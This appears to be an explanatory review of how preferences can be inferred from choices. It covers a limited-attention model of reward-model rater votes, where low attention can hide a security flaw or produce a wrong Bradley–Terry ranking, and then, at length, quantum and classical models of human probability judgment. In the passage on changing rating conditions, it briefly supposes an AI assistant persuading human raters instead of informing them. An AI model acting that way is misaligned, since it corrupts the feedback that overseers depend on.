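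Several rival theories explain the same effects with different mechanisms, such as a stronger response to losses than to gains. Turner, Schley and colleagues say in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice* that researchers rarely put these theories to rigorous quantitative tests. *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models of multi-alternative, multi-attribute choice* reports that comparisons based on choices alone have mostly been inconclusive, so it uses response times from 12 experiments to compare four of the theories.

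### Close calls and hidden differences

Developers who train reward models face a similar problem, because they see raters' choices but want to know the values behind them. Xing analyses it with a simple model of limited attention:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Value here means the judgment a rater would reach after considering everything relevant. Attention is a nonnegative number that can vary between pairs. It is low when a difference is hard to notice or takes a lot of work to check. The default covers anything that affects the vote regardless of value, such as an answer's position on the screen. With no defaults and the same attention on every pair, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

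Two pairs of answers with no default can get the same split of votes for different reasons. In the first pair, the answers differ in value by only 0.2, and raters give them an attention of 1. In the second, one answer contains working code and the other contains code with a security flaw. These answers differ in value by 4, but attention is only 0.05 because the flaw is hard to spot. The log-odds are 0.2 for both pairs, so the better answer gets 55% of the votes in each. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both pairs the same small score gap, and training on those scores would barely discourage the security flaw.

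Making up for low attention takes many more votes, even if the developer knows how much attention raters paid. In this example, any method needs at least 82 votes to pick the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving attention raises that minimum to 325, and if attention is zero, no number of votes is enough.

### How three correct majorities give a wrong ranking

When attention differs between pairs, Bradley–Terry can get the order wrong as well as the size of the gaps. Xing's example has no defaults and three answers, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0. Let ε be a small positive number.

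| Pair | Value gap | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. However, raters clearly see B's advantage over C but can't see most of A's larger advantage over C.

Suppose that raters compare each pair equally often. Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two scores a and b. When the log-odds are small, Bradley–Terry training comes very close to choosing the scores that minimise the squared errors

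(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

2a − b = 2ε

2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B therefore gets the highest score, although A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons.

The same thing happens without the approximation. If ε is 0.3, A wins 57% of its votes against each of B and C. B wins 43% against A but 82% against C, so its average is 62%. That gives B the highest Borda count, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first. The exact scores are about 0.90 for B and 0.76 for A.

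Xing's test of the Arena votes relied on score differences cancelling around a loop, and this example fails it too. The log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero. If every loop adds up to zero, some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly. A developer can set C's score to 0 and find any other answer's score by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that answer to C. Every such chain gives the same total, because two chains with different totals would form a loop that doesn't add up to zero.

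Even votes that pass this test may give scores that don't measure value. Suppose attention is the same in every comparison and raters add one point to any answer with a tidy layout, whatever its content. Every loop adds up to zero and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, but it still ranks a tidy answer above a plain one that is better by half a point.

### What votes alone cannot settle

A more flexible reward model can't solve this problem, because we can't tell from votes how much of the log-odds comes from value, attention or defaults. Xing proves this by choosing arbitrary values for the answers and an arbitrary amount of attention for each pair, then setting each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus attention times the value gap. The model then reproduces every vote share exactly.

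With ε at 0.3, the votes in the example have log-odds of 0.3 for A over B, 0.3 for A over C and 1.5 for B over C. Someone could claim that C is the best answer, with values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and that attention is 1 throughout. With defaults of 1.3 for A over B, 2.3 for A over C and 2.5 for B over C, this account would fit the votes as well as the true one. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not provide evidence against it.

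If we rule out defaults, the majority favours the better answer whenever attention is above zero. In the example, we could then infer from the votes that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not by how much, because a larger gap with less attention predicts the same votes. Ruling out defaults is a strong assumption for chatbot answers, though, because raters may well reward confident wording or familiar formatting for its own sake.

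Response times could supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. The choices indicated which bar was closer but carried almost no information about the size of this gap (0.0001 bits per judgment). Response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The effect of the same gap on people's choices also varied sixfold between the least and most sensitive participants.

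Eye tracking might help detect defaults. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as moving that bar one step closer to the target. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

It isn't clear how well these measurements would work for text. A rater may take a long time because the answers are long, and someone who never notices a security flaw may vote quickly. Annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes, so developers could find out without collecting much new data.

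Changing the conditions of the comparison would be more direct. Xing suggests experiments that vary raters' time, access to information and help from AI. In the earlier example, suppose a fact-checking tool raises attention to 1 on both pairs. The close pair stays at 55%, but the vote for the working code rises from 55% to 98%. This comparison works only if the tool does not change the defaults. An AI assistant that persuades raters as well as informing them could produce the same jump on a pair of equally good answers.

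## How do quantum models of judgment work?

Quantum models of judgment use the probability rules of quantum theory to describe how people answer questions. They start from a geometrical picture in which answering a question can change the opinion behind the answer, whereas some classical models add a term for each influence of one option on another. Several of the quantum models' predictions follow from the geometry alone.

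Quantum models of judgment borrow only the mathematics of quantum theory and do not involve quantum physics in the brain. In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) leave open how neurons might carry out this mathematics. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) add that a quantum description of judgment might emerge from an ordinary classical system, such as a neural network.

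### Probabilities from angles

A quantum model can represent a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1, and a yes-or-no question as a pair of axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. A perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to the yes-axis marks the end of the arrow's projection on that axis. The probability of yes is the square of the projection's length. If the angle between the arrow and the yes-axis is θ, the projection has length cos θ and the probability is cos² θ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1.

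Another question can have its own pair of axes, tilted relative to the first. Answering a question changes the person's state, so after they say yes, their arrow lies along that question's yes-axis, and the next question starts from there. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, describe this as a measurement that creates an opinion rather than just recording one.

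Suppose a pollster asks whether politicians A and B are honest. The yes-axis for A is at 0°, the yes-axis for B is at 30°, and a voter's state is at −15°. If the pollster asks about A first, the state is 15° from A's yes-axis, so the voter says yes with probability cos² 15° = 0.933. That answer moves the state to 0°, which is 30° from B's yes-axis, so the probability of yes to B is 0.75. If the voter says no to A, the state moves to A's no-axis at 90°, and the probability of yes to B is 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the left-hand column of this table, and doing the same with B first gives the right-hand column.

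| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.700 | 0.375 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.233 | 0.125 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| No to both | 0.050 | 0.375 |

The probability of a yes for politician A is 0.933 when the pollster asks about him first and 0.5 when she asks about him second. For politician B, it is 0.5 when he comes first and about 0.717 when he comes second. The Clinton and Gore poll showed a smaller effect of the same kind, in which the more trusted man lost support when asked about second and the less trusted man gained it. The order effect shrinks as the two pairs of axes come closer together and disappears when they coincide.

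Most questions need more than one axis per answer. Busemeyer and colleagues imagine that a question about whether Linda is a feminist also brings to mind whether she is young or old and gay or straight. That makes eight combinations, each with its own axis in an eight-dimensional space. The answer "Yes, she is a feminist" covers four of those axes, which together span a subspace. Its probability is still the squared length of the arrow's projection, but the projection is now onto the whole subspace instead of a single axis.

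Suppose a question about Linda's job brings to mind four professions and two salary levels, which is another eight combinations. Someone with a view on every combination of these features would need 64 axes. Someone who has never thought about feminism and bank jobs together can use just eight dimensions, with two sets of axes, one tilted relative to the other. Psychologists call two questions compatible if they share a set of axes, and incompatible if they need different sets. The order of compatible questions doesn't matter, and if all questions are compatible, the quantum rules give the same probabilities as the classical ones.

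The mathematics does not determine which questions are incompatible. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that people may develop compatible views of things they often consider together, so unfamiliar pairs of questions would produce larger order effects. But they acknowledge that researchers can so far only speculate about this and test their guesses.

### Why agreement doesn't depend on the order

In the table, the voter gives the same answer to both questions with probability 0.75 in either order (0.700 + 0.050 and 0.375 + 0.375). This match between the two orders is called the QQ equality. It holds for any state and any two questions, as long as each answer projects the state as just described.

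To see why, we write ψ for the state and now use A and B for the operations that project an arrow onto the yes-subspaces of the two questions. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. The operation for a no is 1 − A, which keeps the part of the arrow that A removes. BAψ is the result of applying A to ψ and then B.

The squared length of BAψ is the probability of answering yes to A and then yes to B. In the example, the first projection has length 0.966 and the second shortens it by a factor of 0.866, which leaves 0.837, and the square of that is 0.700. The squared length of an arrow is its dot product with itself, and a projection can move from one side of a dot product to the other. The squared length of BAψ is therefore ψ · ABAψ, so the operator ABA represents "yes to both". In the same way, "no to both" has the operator

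(1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA

Adding ABA gives the operator for agreement:

1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B exchanges AB and BA, which leaves the sum unchanged, so the probability of agreement is the same in both orders. In the example, this probability is 1 − 0.933 − 0.5 + 0.5915 + 0.5915 = 0.75, where 0.5915 is the dot product of the state's projections onto the two yes-axes.

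The equality also holds for a whole population, even if people have different states and different axes, because averaging preserves it. But it assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second answer. If a question also supplies new information about a politician, the derivation no longer applies.

Wang and Busemeyer emphasise that the prediction has no free parameters. The equality holds whatever angles a modeller chooses, even after seeing the data. However, each column of the table contains three independent numbers, and the QQ equality leaves five of the six numbers for the two orders free. It does not predict how large an order effect will be or which politician will gain from it.

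### How a detour can raise a probability

Busemeyer and colleagues explain the Linda problem with the same geometry. In a simple example, the state after reading Linda's description is at 0°, the "feminist" axis is at 40° and the "bank teller" axis is at 80°. Someone who considers only whether Linda is a bank teller projects the state directly across 80°, which gives a probability of cos² 80° = 0.030. Someone who considers "feminist and bank teller" can project the state onto the feminist axis first, with probability cos² 40° = 0.587. The bank-teller axis is another 40° away, so the probability of both is 0.587 × 0.587 = 0.344. This makes the conjunction more than ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone.

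In psychological terms, it is hard to imagine the Linda of the story working in a bank. Once people think of her as a feminist, they disregard some details of the story and can more easily imagine that a feminist might be a bank teller.

The order matters because considering "bank teller" before "feminist" gives 0.030 × 0.587 = 0.018, which is less than the probability of "bank teller" alone, so there is no fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore add a rule that people consider the likelier event first, unless one event causes the other, when they start with the cause. They suggest that people start with the likelier event because it fits the story better and comes to mind sooner, and because people tend to look for things they can confirm.

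This rule is a claim about psychology and does not follow from quantum theory. It also requires people to know which event is more likely before they have estimated either probability. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that ranking two events is easier than estimating the chance of a sequence.

The model explains the disjunction fallacy by treating "feminist or bank teller" as the opposite of "neither". The likelier part of "neither" is "not a bank teller", so people consider it first. With the same angles, "neither" has a probability of 0.569, which leaves 0.431 for "feminist or bank teller", less than the 0.587 for "feminist" alone. From most to least probable, the four statements are "feminist", "feminist or bank teller", "feminist and bank teller", and "bank teller". Average judgments in a 1984 experiment by Morier and Borgida had the same ranking, though the numbers were much less extreme.

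The model's geometry also rules out some errors. The model calculates the probability of a conjunction by multiplying the probability of the likelier event by a number no greater than 1. A conjunction can therefore seem more probable than its less likely part, but not more probable than both parts, which researchers call a double conjunction fallacy. The model also rules out the equivalent error for "or", and it rules out any conjunction fallacy when both events are equally likely. It doesn't allow one for an event and its opposite either, because projecting onto a yes-axis and then onto the no-axis at right angles to it gives a probability of zero.

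In the quantum model, a conjunction fallacy also requires that the more likely event make the other one more probable. In the Linda example, thinking of her as a feminist raises the probability that she is a bank teller from 0.030 to 0.587. A theory in which people average the probabilities of the two events does not require this.

### Interference

Linda either is or isn't a feminist. Under the classical law of total probability, the probability that she is a bank teller must therefore equal the probability that she is a feminist bank teller plus the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. In the example, the path through "feminist" has a probability of 0.344 and the path through "not a feminist" has 0.171. Their sum is 0.515, but the direct probability that she is a bank teller is 0.030.

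The reason is that quantum models add the projections before squaring if the person has not first decided whether Linda is a feminist. The final projection has a length of 0.587 by way of "feminist" and 0.413 by way of "not a feminist", but the second points in the opposite direction, so it counts as −0.413. The two add up to 0.174, and squaring this gives a probability of 0.030. If the person first decides whether Linda is a feminist, the model squares the projections before adding them, so the total probability of then saying that she is a bank teller is 0.515. The difference between 0.030 and 0.515 is called interference, after the way waves can cancel each other out.

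Interference also offers an explanation of the disjunction effect. In Tversky and Shafir's holiday problem, 54% of participants chose to buy a holiday if they had passed an exam, 57% if they had failed and 32% if they did not know the result. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, describe the effect as a violation of the law of total probability, under which the third figure should lie between the first two.

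Suppose that students who don't know the result think they are equally likely to have passed or failed. The paths through "passed" and "failed" then contribute 0.27 and 0.285 to the probability of buying, for a total of 0.555. In a quantum model, each path ends in an arrow in the "buy" subspace, and the squared length of their sum is

0.27 + 0.285 + 2 × √(0.27 × 0.285) × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two arrows. An angle of about 115° gives 0.32, the observed figure. At 90°, the last term is zero and the classical answer returns.

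The modeller chose φ to match the result, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. With the same two starting figures, other angles could produce almost any result from 11% to 100%. The model also needs more than two dimensions, because with only two, the chances of buying after a pass and after a fail would have to add up to 100%, and they add up to 111%. Interference explains the disjunction effect only if something other than the 32% result determines the angle, such as another experiment with the same people or a psychological reason why thoughts of passing and failing should conflict.

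### Noisy answers

The model so far assumes that an answer always matches the state. Someone whose arrow lies on the feminist axis will certainly call Linda a feminist, and will do so again if asked straight away. But people misread questions and move sliders carelessly. Noisy measurements, which physicists call POVMs (positive operator-valued measures), allow for these errors. For example, a person on the feminist axis might say no 5% of the time.

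Adding noise lets a model account for inconsistent answers to a repeated question, but it requires at least one extra parameter to describe how noisy each question is. The model can also lose its sharpest prediction, the QQ equality, because noisy measurements need not satisfy it. The equality still holds under the simplest kind of noise, in which people record the wrong answer at random, equally often for yes and no and in both question orders. The proportion of agreements that these errors turn into disagreements is then the same in both orders, as is the proportion of disagreements that they turn into agreements.

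### Remembering an earlier answer

Quantum models have more trouble accounting for memory. Suppose the pollster asks about A, then B, then A again. In the example, a voter who says yes to A the first time will do so again only 62.5% of the time, because answering the question about B has changed the state. Many real voters would repeat their first answer, if only because they remember it. Fuyama and colleagues explain that projections can't produce both order effects and answers that always repeat. For the answers to repeat, the two projections must have the same effect on the state in either order, which eliminates the order effect.

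A quantum instrument avoids this by using one rule for the probability of each answer and another for the state after that answer, whereas a projection ties the two together. The second rule can change what the person believes about B without disturbing their answer to A, or leave a record of what they said.

Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, compare three models that deal with memory. One, by Ozawa and Khrennikov, assumes that everyone starts with a definite yes or no opinion on each of two questions, A and B. Some people report their opinions unchanged. Others, after answering one question, take the opposite view on the other. The rest take the same view on both. Suppose a person in this last group starts with no on A and yes on B. She says no to both if A comes first and yes to both if B comes first,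 and she gives the same answers if the pollster asks again.

This model produces order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality together. The equality holds because people who make their opinions match always give the same answer to both questions, people who make them differ never do, and the order makes no difference to people who simply report their opinions. But the four possible pairs of opinions and three types of people make twelve groups, so the model has eleven free proportions to describe the six independent numbers in the two orders. Since everybody starts with definite opinions, the model could also be described with ordinary probability. Tull and Ozawa point out that simple classical models of this kind can produce all the effects at once.

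Another of the three models keeps the tilted axes and adds a memory of previous answers. A person answers a question by projection the first time, so the QQ equality still follows from the geometry. If the question comes up again, they repeat their earlier answer, which may no longer match their belief because the questions in between have moved the state. The third model includes both people who repeat a remembered answer and people who reconsider the question and may change their minds.

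Instruments in general are much less restrictive than these examples. They can satisfy or violate the QQ equality, as Fuyama and colleagues note, so a modeller who allows any instrument cannot use the equality as a test.

### From probabilities to ratings

People often give a percentage instead of a yes or no, and their percentages contain errors that the 2011 model rules out. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, developed the quantum sequential sampler to account for such percentages, including those from their survey about the 2020 presidential election. The model calculates a private probability with quantum rules, then turns it into a stated percentage with an ordinary random process.

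For each pair of events A and B, a classical model needs three numbers: the probability of A, the probability of B, and the probability of B given A. The quantum rules add at most three more, which measure how the probabilities of pairs of answers change when the questions are asked in reverse order. In the politicians example, reversing the order lowers the probability of "yes to both" from 0.700 to 0.375 and raises the probability of "no to both" from 0.050 to 0.375. Both changes are 0.325 in size because the QQ equality requires them to be equal.

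Participants judged three events in three pairs, which could require fifteen numbers to model. Huang and colleagues reduced these to seven by using a single interference parameter for all the pairs. To do this, they assumed that the QQ equality normally holds, that interference has the same strength in every pair, and that it normally affects only the less likely event. If this parameter is zero, the private probabilities are classical. If its value would produce impossible probabilities, such as negative ones, the model uses the nearest permissible values instead, and the QQ equality can fail.

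The rating begins as a spread of possible values centred on 50 and drifts up or down the scale from 0 to 100. The higher the private probability, the more often the rating steps up rather than down. Three more parameters control the initial spread, the strength of the drift and a general bias towards high or low ratings, bringing the total to ten.

The bias lets the model explain why people's ratings for an event and its opposite often add up to more than 100%. If it adds five points to each rating, for example, 60% and 40% become 65% and 45%, which add up to 110%. Random variation in the ratings also makes double conjunction fallacies possible, although the private probabilities still rule them out because the likelier event comes first.

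The sampler can represent two important results that the 2011 model could not, but neither comes from its quantum part. A classical model with the same kind of rating process could also produce ratings that add up to more than 100%. The quantum part is justified only if the interference parameter improves the model's predictions when everything else stays the same.

### Beliefs, attitudes and choices among options

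Most of this work is about beliefs and attitudes, such as whether a politician is honest, what Linda does for a living or who will win Ohio. Researchers have also applied the same mathematics to memory, perception and judgments of similarity. The disjunction effect is closer to preference because students decide whether to buy a holiday, but the holiday stays the same and only their knowledge of the exam result changes.

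When people choose among several options, adding a decoy can make a target option more popular. The basic quantum formalism does not by itself predict this attraction effect. Suppose each option has its own axis or subspace. The target's probability depends only on the angle between the state and the target's axis, so it stays the same if adding the decoy moves neither. To produce the effect, the modeller has to assume that seeing the decoy moves the state or the axis.

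A small turn of the state would be enough to produce the decoy's effect. If the target is at 0°, its rival is at 90° and the state is at 45°, the target and rival each get half of the choices. If noticing that the target beats the decoy turns the state to 40°, the target's share rises to 59%. That gain of nine percentage points is close to the average that Huber and colleagues found. But the geometry doesn't require the state to turn towards the target, or by five degrees, so the angle plays the same role as a context term in a classical model.

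Quantum decision theory, a separate approach, does address choices among options directly. In this theory, the probability of choosing an option is the sum of a utility factor, which reflects a rational evaluation, and an attraction factor, which reflects subconscious attitudes. Its developers have suggested that these factors can explain the decoy effect. However, the modeller still needs a psychological reason to expect a decoy to make the target, rather than its rival, more attractive. Decision field theory, a classical model, already provides one.

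## Does the evidence favour quantum models over classical ones?

The best evidence for quantum models of judgment is a correct prediction about opinion polls. However, several classical models make the same prediction, and the simplest quantum models fail other tests. A newer quantum model predicted people's probability ratings better than a leading classical one, but the two differ in more than their rules of probability. Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions and beliefs, so it bears only indirectly on how people choose between two chatbot answers.

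### A prediction about opinion polls

Quantum models of question order predict that two yes-or-no answers should disagree equally often in either order, a property called the QQ equality. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers about the two men in one order and 22.5% did in the other, although each man's rating shifted by seven or eight points. Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer (2014) tested 72 data sets, mostly from national surveys, and found that the equality, which has no parameters to fit, held closely.

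The match in the Clinton and Gore poll is closer than the theory requires, since with about 1,000 participants, chance alone would typically put two or three points between the two figures. The 72 data sets together are much better evidence than any one of them. The equality would hold automatically if question order made no difference, but Costello and Watts report in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that most of the data sets had statistically significant order effects. They add that the equality does not seem to hold when the two questions aren't consecutive.

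### Classical models that make the same prediction

A correct prediction favours a theory only if its rivals would have predicted something else. Kang proves that a simple classical habit also produces the equality. Suppose that people answer the second question by repeating their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer it as they would have if it had come first. Let a and b be the shares who say yes to questions A and B when each comes first. The two answers then disagree with probability

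(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so disagreement is equally common in either order. There is still an order effect, because asking A first changes the share who say yes to B by r(a − b), which moves it towards A's share.

This version treats people's opinions of the two politicians as unrelated, so it predicts too much disagreement in the Clinton and Gore poll (about 29%). Allowing the opinions to be related easily fixes this. Suppose that 50% of people trust Clinton, 68% trust Gore, and 38% trust exactly one of them, and that 42% of people, whatever their opinions, copy their first answer. Clinton then gets 50% when asked about first and 58% when asked about second, Gore gets 68% and 60%, and 22% of people give different answers about the two politicians in either order. To the nearest point, these figures all match the poll except Clinton's 58%, which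 was 57% in the poll.

Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder described a whole class of such repeat-choice models in 2017, and these also predict the QQ equality.

Wang and her colleagues already had a good reply to the copying explanation. If copying causes order effects, they should be largest when the two first-position ratings are furthest apart, but the correlation between the size of the effect and that gap was only .04 across the human data. Copying can only pull two ratings together, so it also can't explain why Gingrich's and Dole's moved apart. Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, describe two more Gallup polls that don't fit the copying explanation. In one, about racial hostility, both percentages rose by ten points or more when the question came second. In the other, about admitting two baseball players to the Hall of Fame, both fell by 12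 points.

So copying alone cannot be the general explanation. A classical model can also include people who change their second opinion to contrast with their first answer. The twelve-group model in the previous section does this, and it satisfies the equality whatever the size of each group. A quantum model can also fit shifts in different directions, but only because its angles are free parameters. Moreira and Wichert argue that the quantum calculation of order effects does not use interference, and that a classical model built from projections gives the same results.

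Any violation of the equality is also likely to be small. Kang shows that if people repeat a yes more often than a no, the gap between the two disagreement rates is the difference in repetition rates times the difference in first-position ratings. Suppose people repeat a yes 50% of the time and a no 30%. With Clinton's and Gore's ratings, the gap would be 0.20 × 0.18, or 3.6 percentage points. That is not much more than the sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people, so only a large collection of polls could reveal it.

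Costello and Watts propose a classical mechanism that, unlike the quantum model, predicts the direction of order effects. They assume that people judge how likely something is by drawing examples from memory. Examples that counted towards a yes on the first question remain active, so people are more likely to draw them again for the second. Asking the first question should therefore raise agreement with the second if the two tend to be true together, and lower it if they tend not to be. They also derive the QQ equality from this account. Order effects in the 72 data sets correlated with the association between the questions (r = .41), and more strongly in the 17 with the largest effects (r = .71).

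This account has two problems. Association is symmetric, so the formula moves both answers by the same amount in the same direction, but Clinton's rating rose and Gore's fell. Some of the correlation also arises automatically, because the measure of association uses the answers of people who had just said yes to the first question, and those answers make up part of the order effect.

### Where the simplest quantum models fail

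In the simplest quantum models, each answer has a single axis, so after a yes to question A, the chance of a yes to B depends only on the angle between the two yes-axes. The same angle determines the chance of a yes to A after a yes to B. Among people who say yes to the first question, the share who also say yes to the second must therefore be the same whichever question comes first.

*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) derived a set of conditions from this and checked them against existing data. The great majority of cases failed them. The Clinton and Gore poll suggests why. Its published figures imply that roughly nine in ten people who had just called Clinton honest also called Gore honest, but only about three in four of those who had just called Gore honest said the same of Clinton.

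Larger models, in which an answer covers several axes, don't have to satisfy these conditions. Quantum modellers had expected to need such models, so the result doesn't refute the quantum approach. But it does mean that the two-dimensional pictures used to introduce the theory, including the examples in the previous section, can't describe most real polls. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call for equally sharp tests of the larger models.

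A British poll raises a similar problem. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) analyses a survey in which Ipsos put leading questions from a television comedy to 2,158 people. Support for bringing back national service was 45% after questions about youth unemployment and teenage crime, compared with 34% after questions about war and weapons.

Brody first tried a quantum model with one axis each for yes, unsure and no. In such a model, the percentage for any answer to the second question is a weighted average of the percentages for the first, so no answer to the second question can be more popular than the most popular answer to the first. Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove this limit. The model therefore can't fit one version of the survey, in which 52% of people said yes to the first question and 81% said yes to the second. Brody found a more elaborate quantum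 scheme that could fit the poll, but testing its assumptions requires new data.

Brody also takes the 11-point difference in support for national service as proof that classical probability fails. That would follow only if the earlier questions did not change people's opinions, but the comedy's joke depends on the questions changing them.

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci then turned to the Linda problem. If people judge "feminist and bank teller" by silently considering "feminist" first, as the quantum explanation assumes, then asking them the two questions aloud should produce an order effect at least as large as the conjunction fallacy. Suppose people rate the conjunction ten points more probable than "bank teller" alone. Everyone who says yes to both questions has said yes to "bank teller", so the share who say yes to "bank teller" must rise by at least ten points when the feminist question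 comes first.

In *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2018), the three researchers ran this experiment with Linda and other characters, on paper and on computers, with and without payment. They tested for the order effect, the QQ equality and the conditions for single-axis models. The results conflicted with the quantum predictions, and the researchers concluded that the quantum explanation of the fallacy probably fails. A defender could say that silently weighing two possibilities differs from answering two questions aloud. But the quantum explanation would then lose its connection with question-order effects, which is a large part of its appeal.

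### When the same question comes back

Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, raised the problem from the previous section, that projections can't combine order effects with answers that always repeat. They accept that some answers change, since someone who wants a chocolate bar may change her mind after a question about losing weight. But if she has just said she likes chocolate, it would be bizarre for her to deny it a moment later.

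Khrennikov and colleagues also showed that noisy measurements don't help, because a noisy measurement that always gives the same answer twice has to be an ordinary projection.

The obvious reply is that people remember what they said. Khrennikov and colleagues consider this irrelevant, because they want to know whether one mathematical theory can account for both facts. They acknowledge that conventional cognitive theories face the same challenge. But the copying model above can account for both, since someone who copies her answer about Clinton when asked about Gore can repeat it when asked about Clinton again.

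Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, solved the problem with the quantum instruments described in the previous section. In the example they used to prove that this works, everyone gives opposite answers to the two questions. In the poll, only about 22% of people gave opposite answers about Clinton and Gore. The example therefore proves that quantum theory can accommodate both effects, but it doesn't describe real respondents. It also abandons the tilted axes that led to the QQ equality, since the two questions share a single set of axes.

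The twelve-group model is more realistic than its predecessors, but it requires everyone to repeat their first answer. Only one of the three models that Busemeyer and colleagues compared in 2025 allows some people to change their answers, as some participants did in an experiment.

That flexibility makes the model harder to test. In the previous section's example, voters who reconsider give the same answer again 62.5% of the time. If 90% of real voters repeated their answer, the model could fit this by assuming that 73% answered from memory. It could fit any rate from 62.5% to 100% by changing that share.

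The whole dispute depends on the assumption that everyone gives the same answer when asked a question twice in a row. Few people have checked this, so more data would help. Busemeyer and colleagues say there is "very scant evidence" for it. Experimental psychologists usually try to prevent people from recalling their earlier answers, often by putting other items between repetitions of a question.

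### Noise as an explanation of probability errors

Classical theories also offer explanations of the Linda effect and other non-additive judgments. One is Costello and Watts's probability plus noise model. It assumes that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, but misread each example with probability d. The average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) × true probability + d

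which is closer to 50% than the true probability. The model also assumes that people make more errors with combinations of events. Suppose that Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. If people misread 10% of examples for the first and 15% for the second, their average estimates will be 14% and 17.8%. The conjunction now seems more probable, although people started from consistent probabilities.

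The model also predicts which errors should cancel. Costello and Watts asked people for probabilities of weather and of economic or political events, and combined the ratings in ways that should always give zero under classical probability:

| Combination of ratings | Noise model | Average in three groups |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.00, 0.03, −0.07 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 0.25, 0.28, 0.38 |
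| P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B) | d | 0.24, 0.20, 0.43 |

Each rating contributes one d. In the first row, two d's are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel. In the other rows, one d is left over. The data follow this pattern closely.

Busemeyer and colleagues' 2011 quantum model can't produce it. If people consider A before B, the model divides the probability of A exactly between "A and B" and "A and not B", so the second row has to be zero. If they consider B first, the third row has to be zero. If they always start with the likelier event, the second and third rows can both be positive, but the first row then falls below zero by as much as one of them rises. Huang and colleagues, who include two of the 2011 model's developers, accept that it can't explain these results.

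They also list problems with the noise model. It pulls estimates towards 50% even for impossible events, such as "there is a flying cat made of cheese outside my house". It produces the Linda effect only if people draw a new sample of memories for each question, which seems wasteful. It also can't explain conjunction fallacies when the probabilities are above 50%, which Yearsley and Trueblood observed in judgments about the 2016 US primaries. Costello and Watts reply that their account of the fallacy assumes events come in no particular order, but that experiment also varied the order.

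The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes a similar prediction for a different reason. In this model, people recall examples correctly but know that a few examples are weak evidence, so they combine the count with a prior belief centred on 50%. In one version, this is the same as adding one imaginary example for the event and one against it. Suppose someone draws 20 examples for "bank teller", with a true probability of 5%, and only 5 for "feminist bank teller", with a true probability of 4%. The average estimates will be 9% and 17%. The fallacy occurs because the smaller sample gives the prior more influence.

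### The contest over election forecasts

Huang and colleagues used an election survey to compare the Bayesian sampler with their own quantum sequential sampler. They recruited 1,451 people and analysed 1,162, after excluding those who failed an attention check, gave incomplete answers or looked like bots. In 59.4% of cases, participants rated two events occurring together as more likely than at least one of the events. In 36.7% of cases, they rated the combination as more likely than either event, which the 2011 quantum model and the noise model both rule out.

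Those rates are less striking than they look, because Huang and colleagues counted a difference of any size as an error. If someone moved the slider at random, the rating for "both" would be the highest of the three a third of the time and the middle one another third. Noise could therefore account for many of the errors, and people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer of them. But noise alone would not explain why the ratings for an event and its opposite added up to more than 100% in 72.1% of cases, since random slider movements would produce that about half the time.

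Imannezhad and colleagues, one of whom also helped develop the quantum sampler, report that it consistently outperformed the Bayesian sampler in several generalization tests. In such a test, researchers fit a model to some of the data, then use the same parameter values to predict the rest. For example, they might fit it to ratings of single states and of "both", then predict ratings of "either". A model that has used its extra parameters to fit noise in the first set will do badly on the second. The result is therefore better evidence than a close fit to all the data at once, especially for a model with ten parameters.

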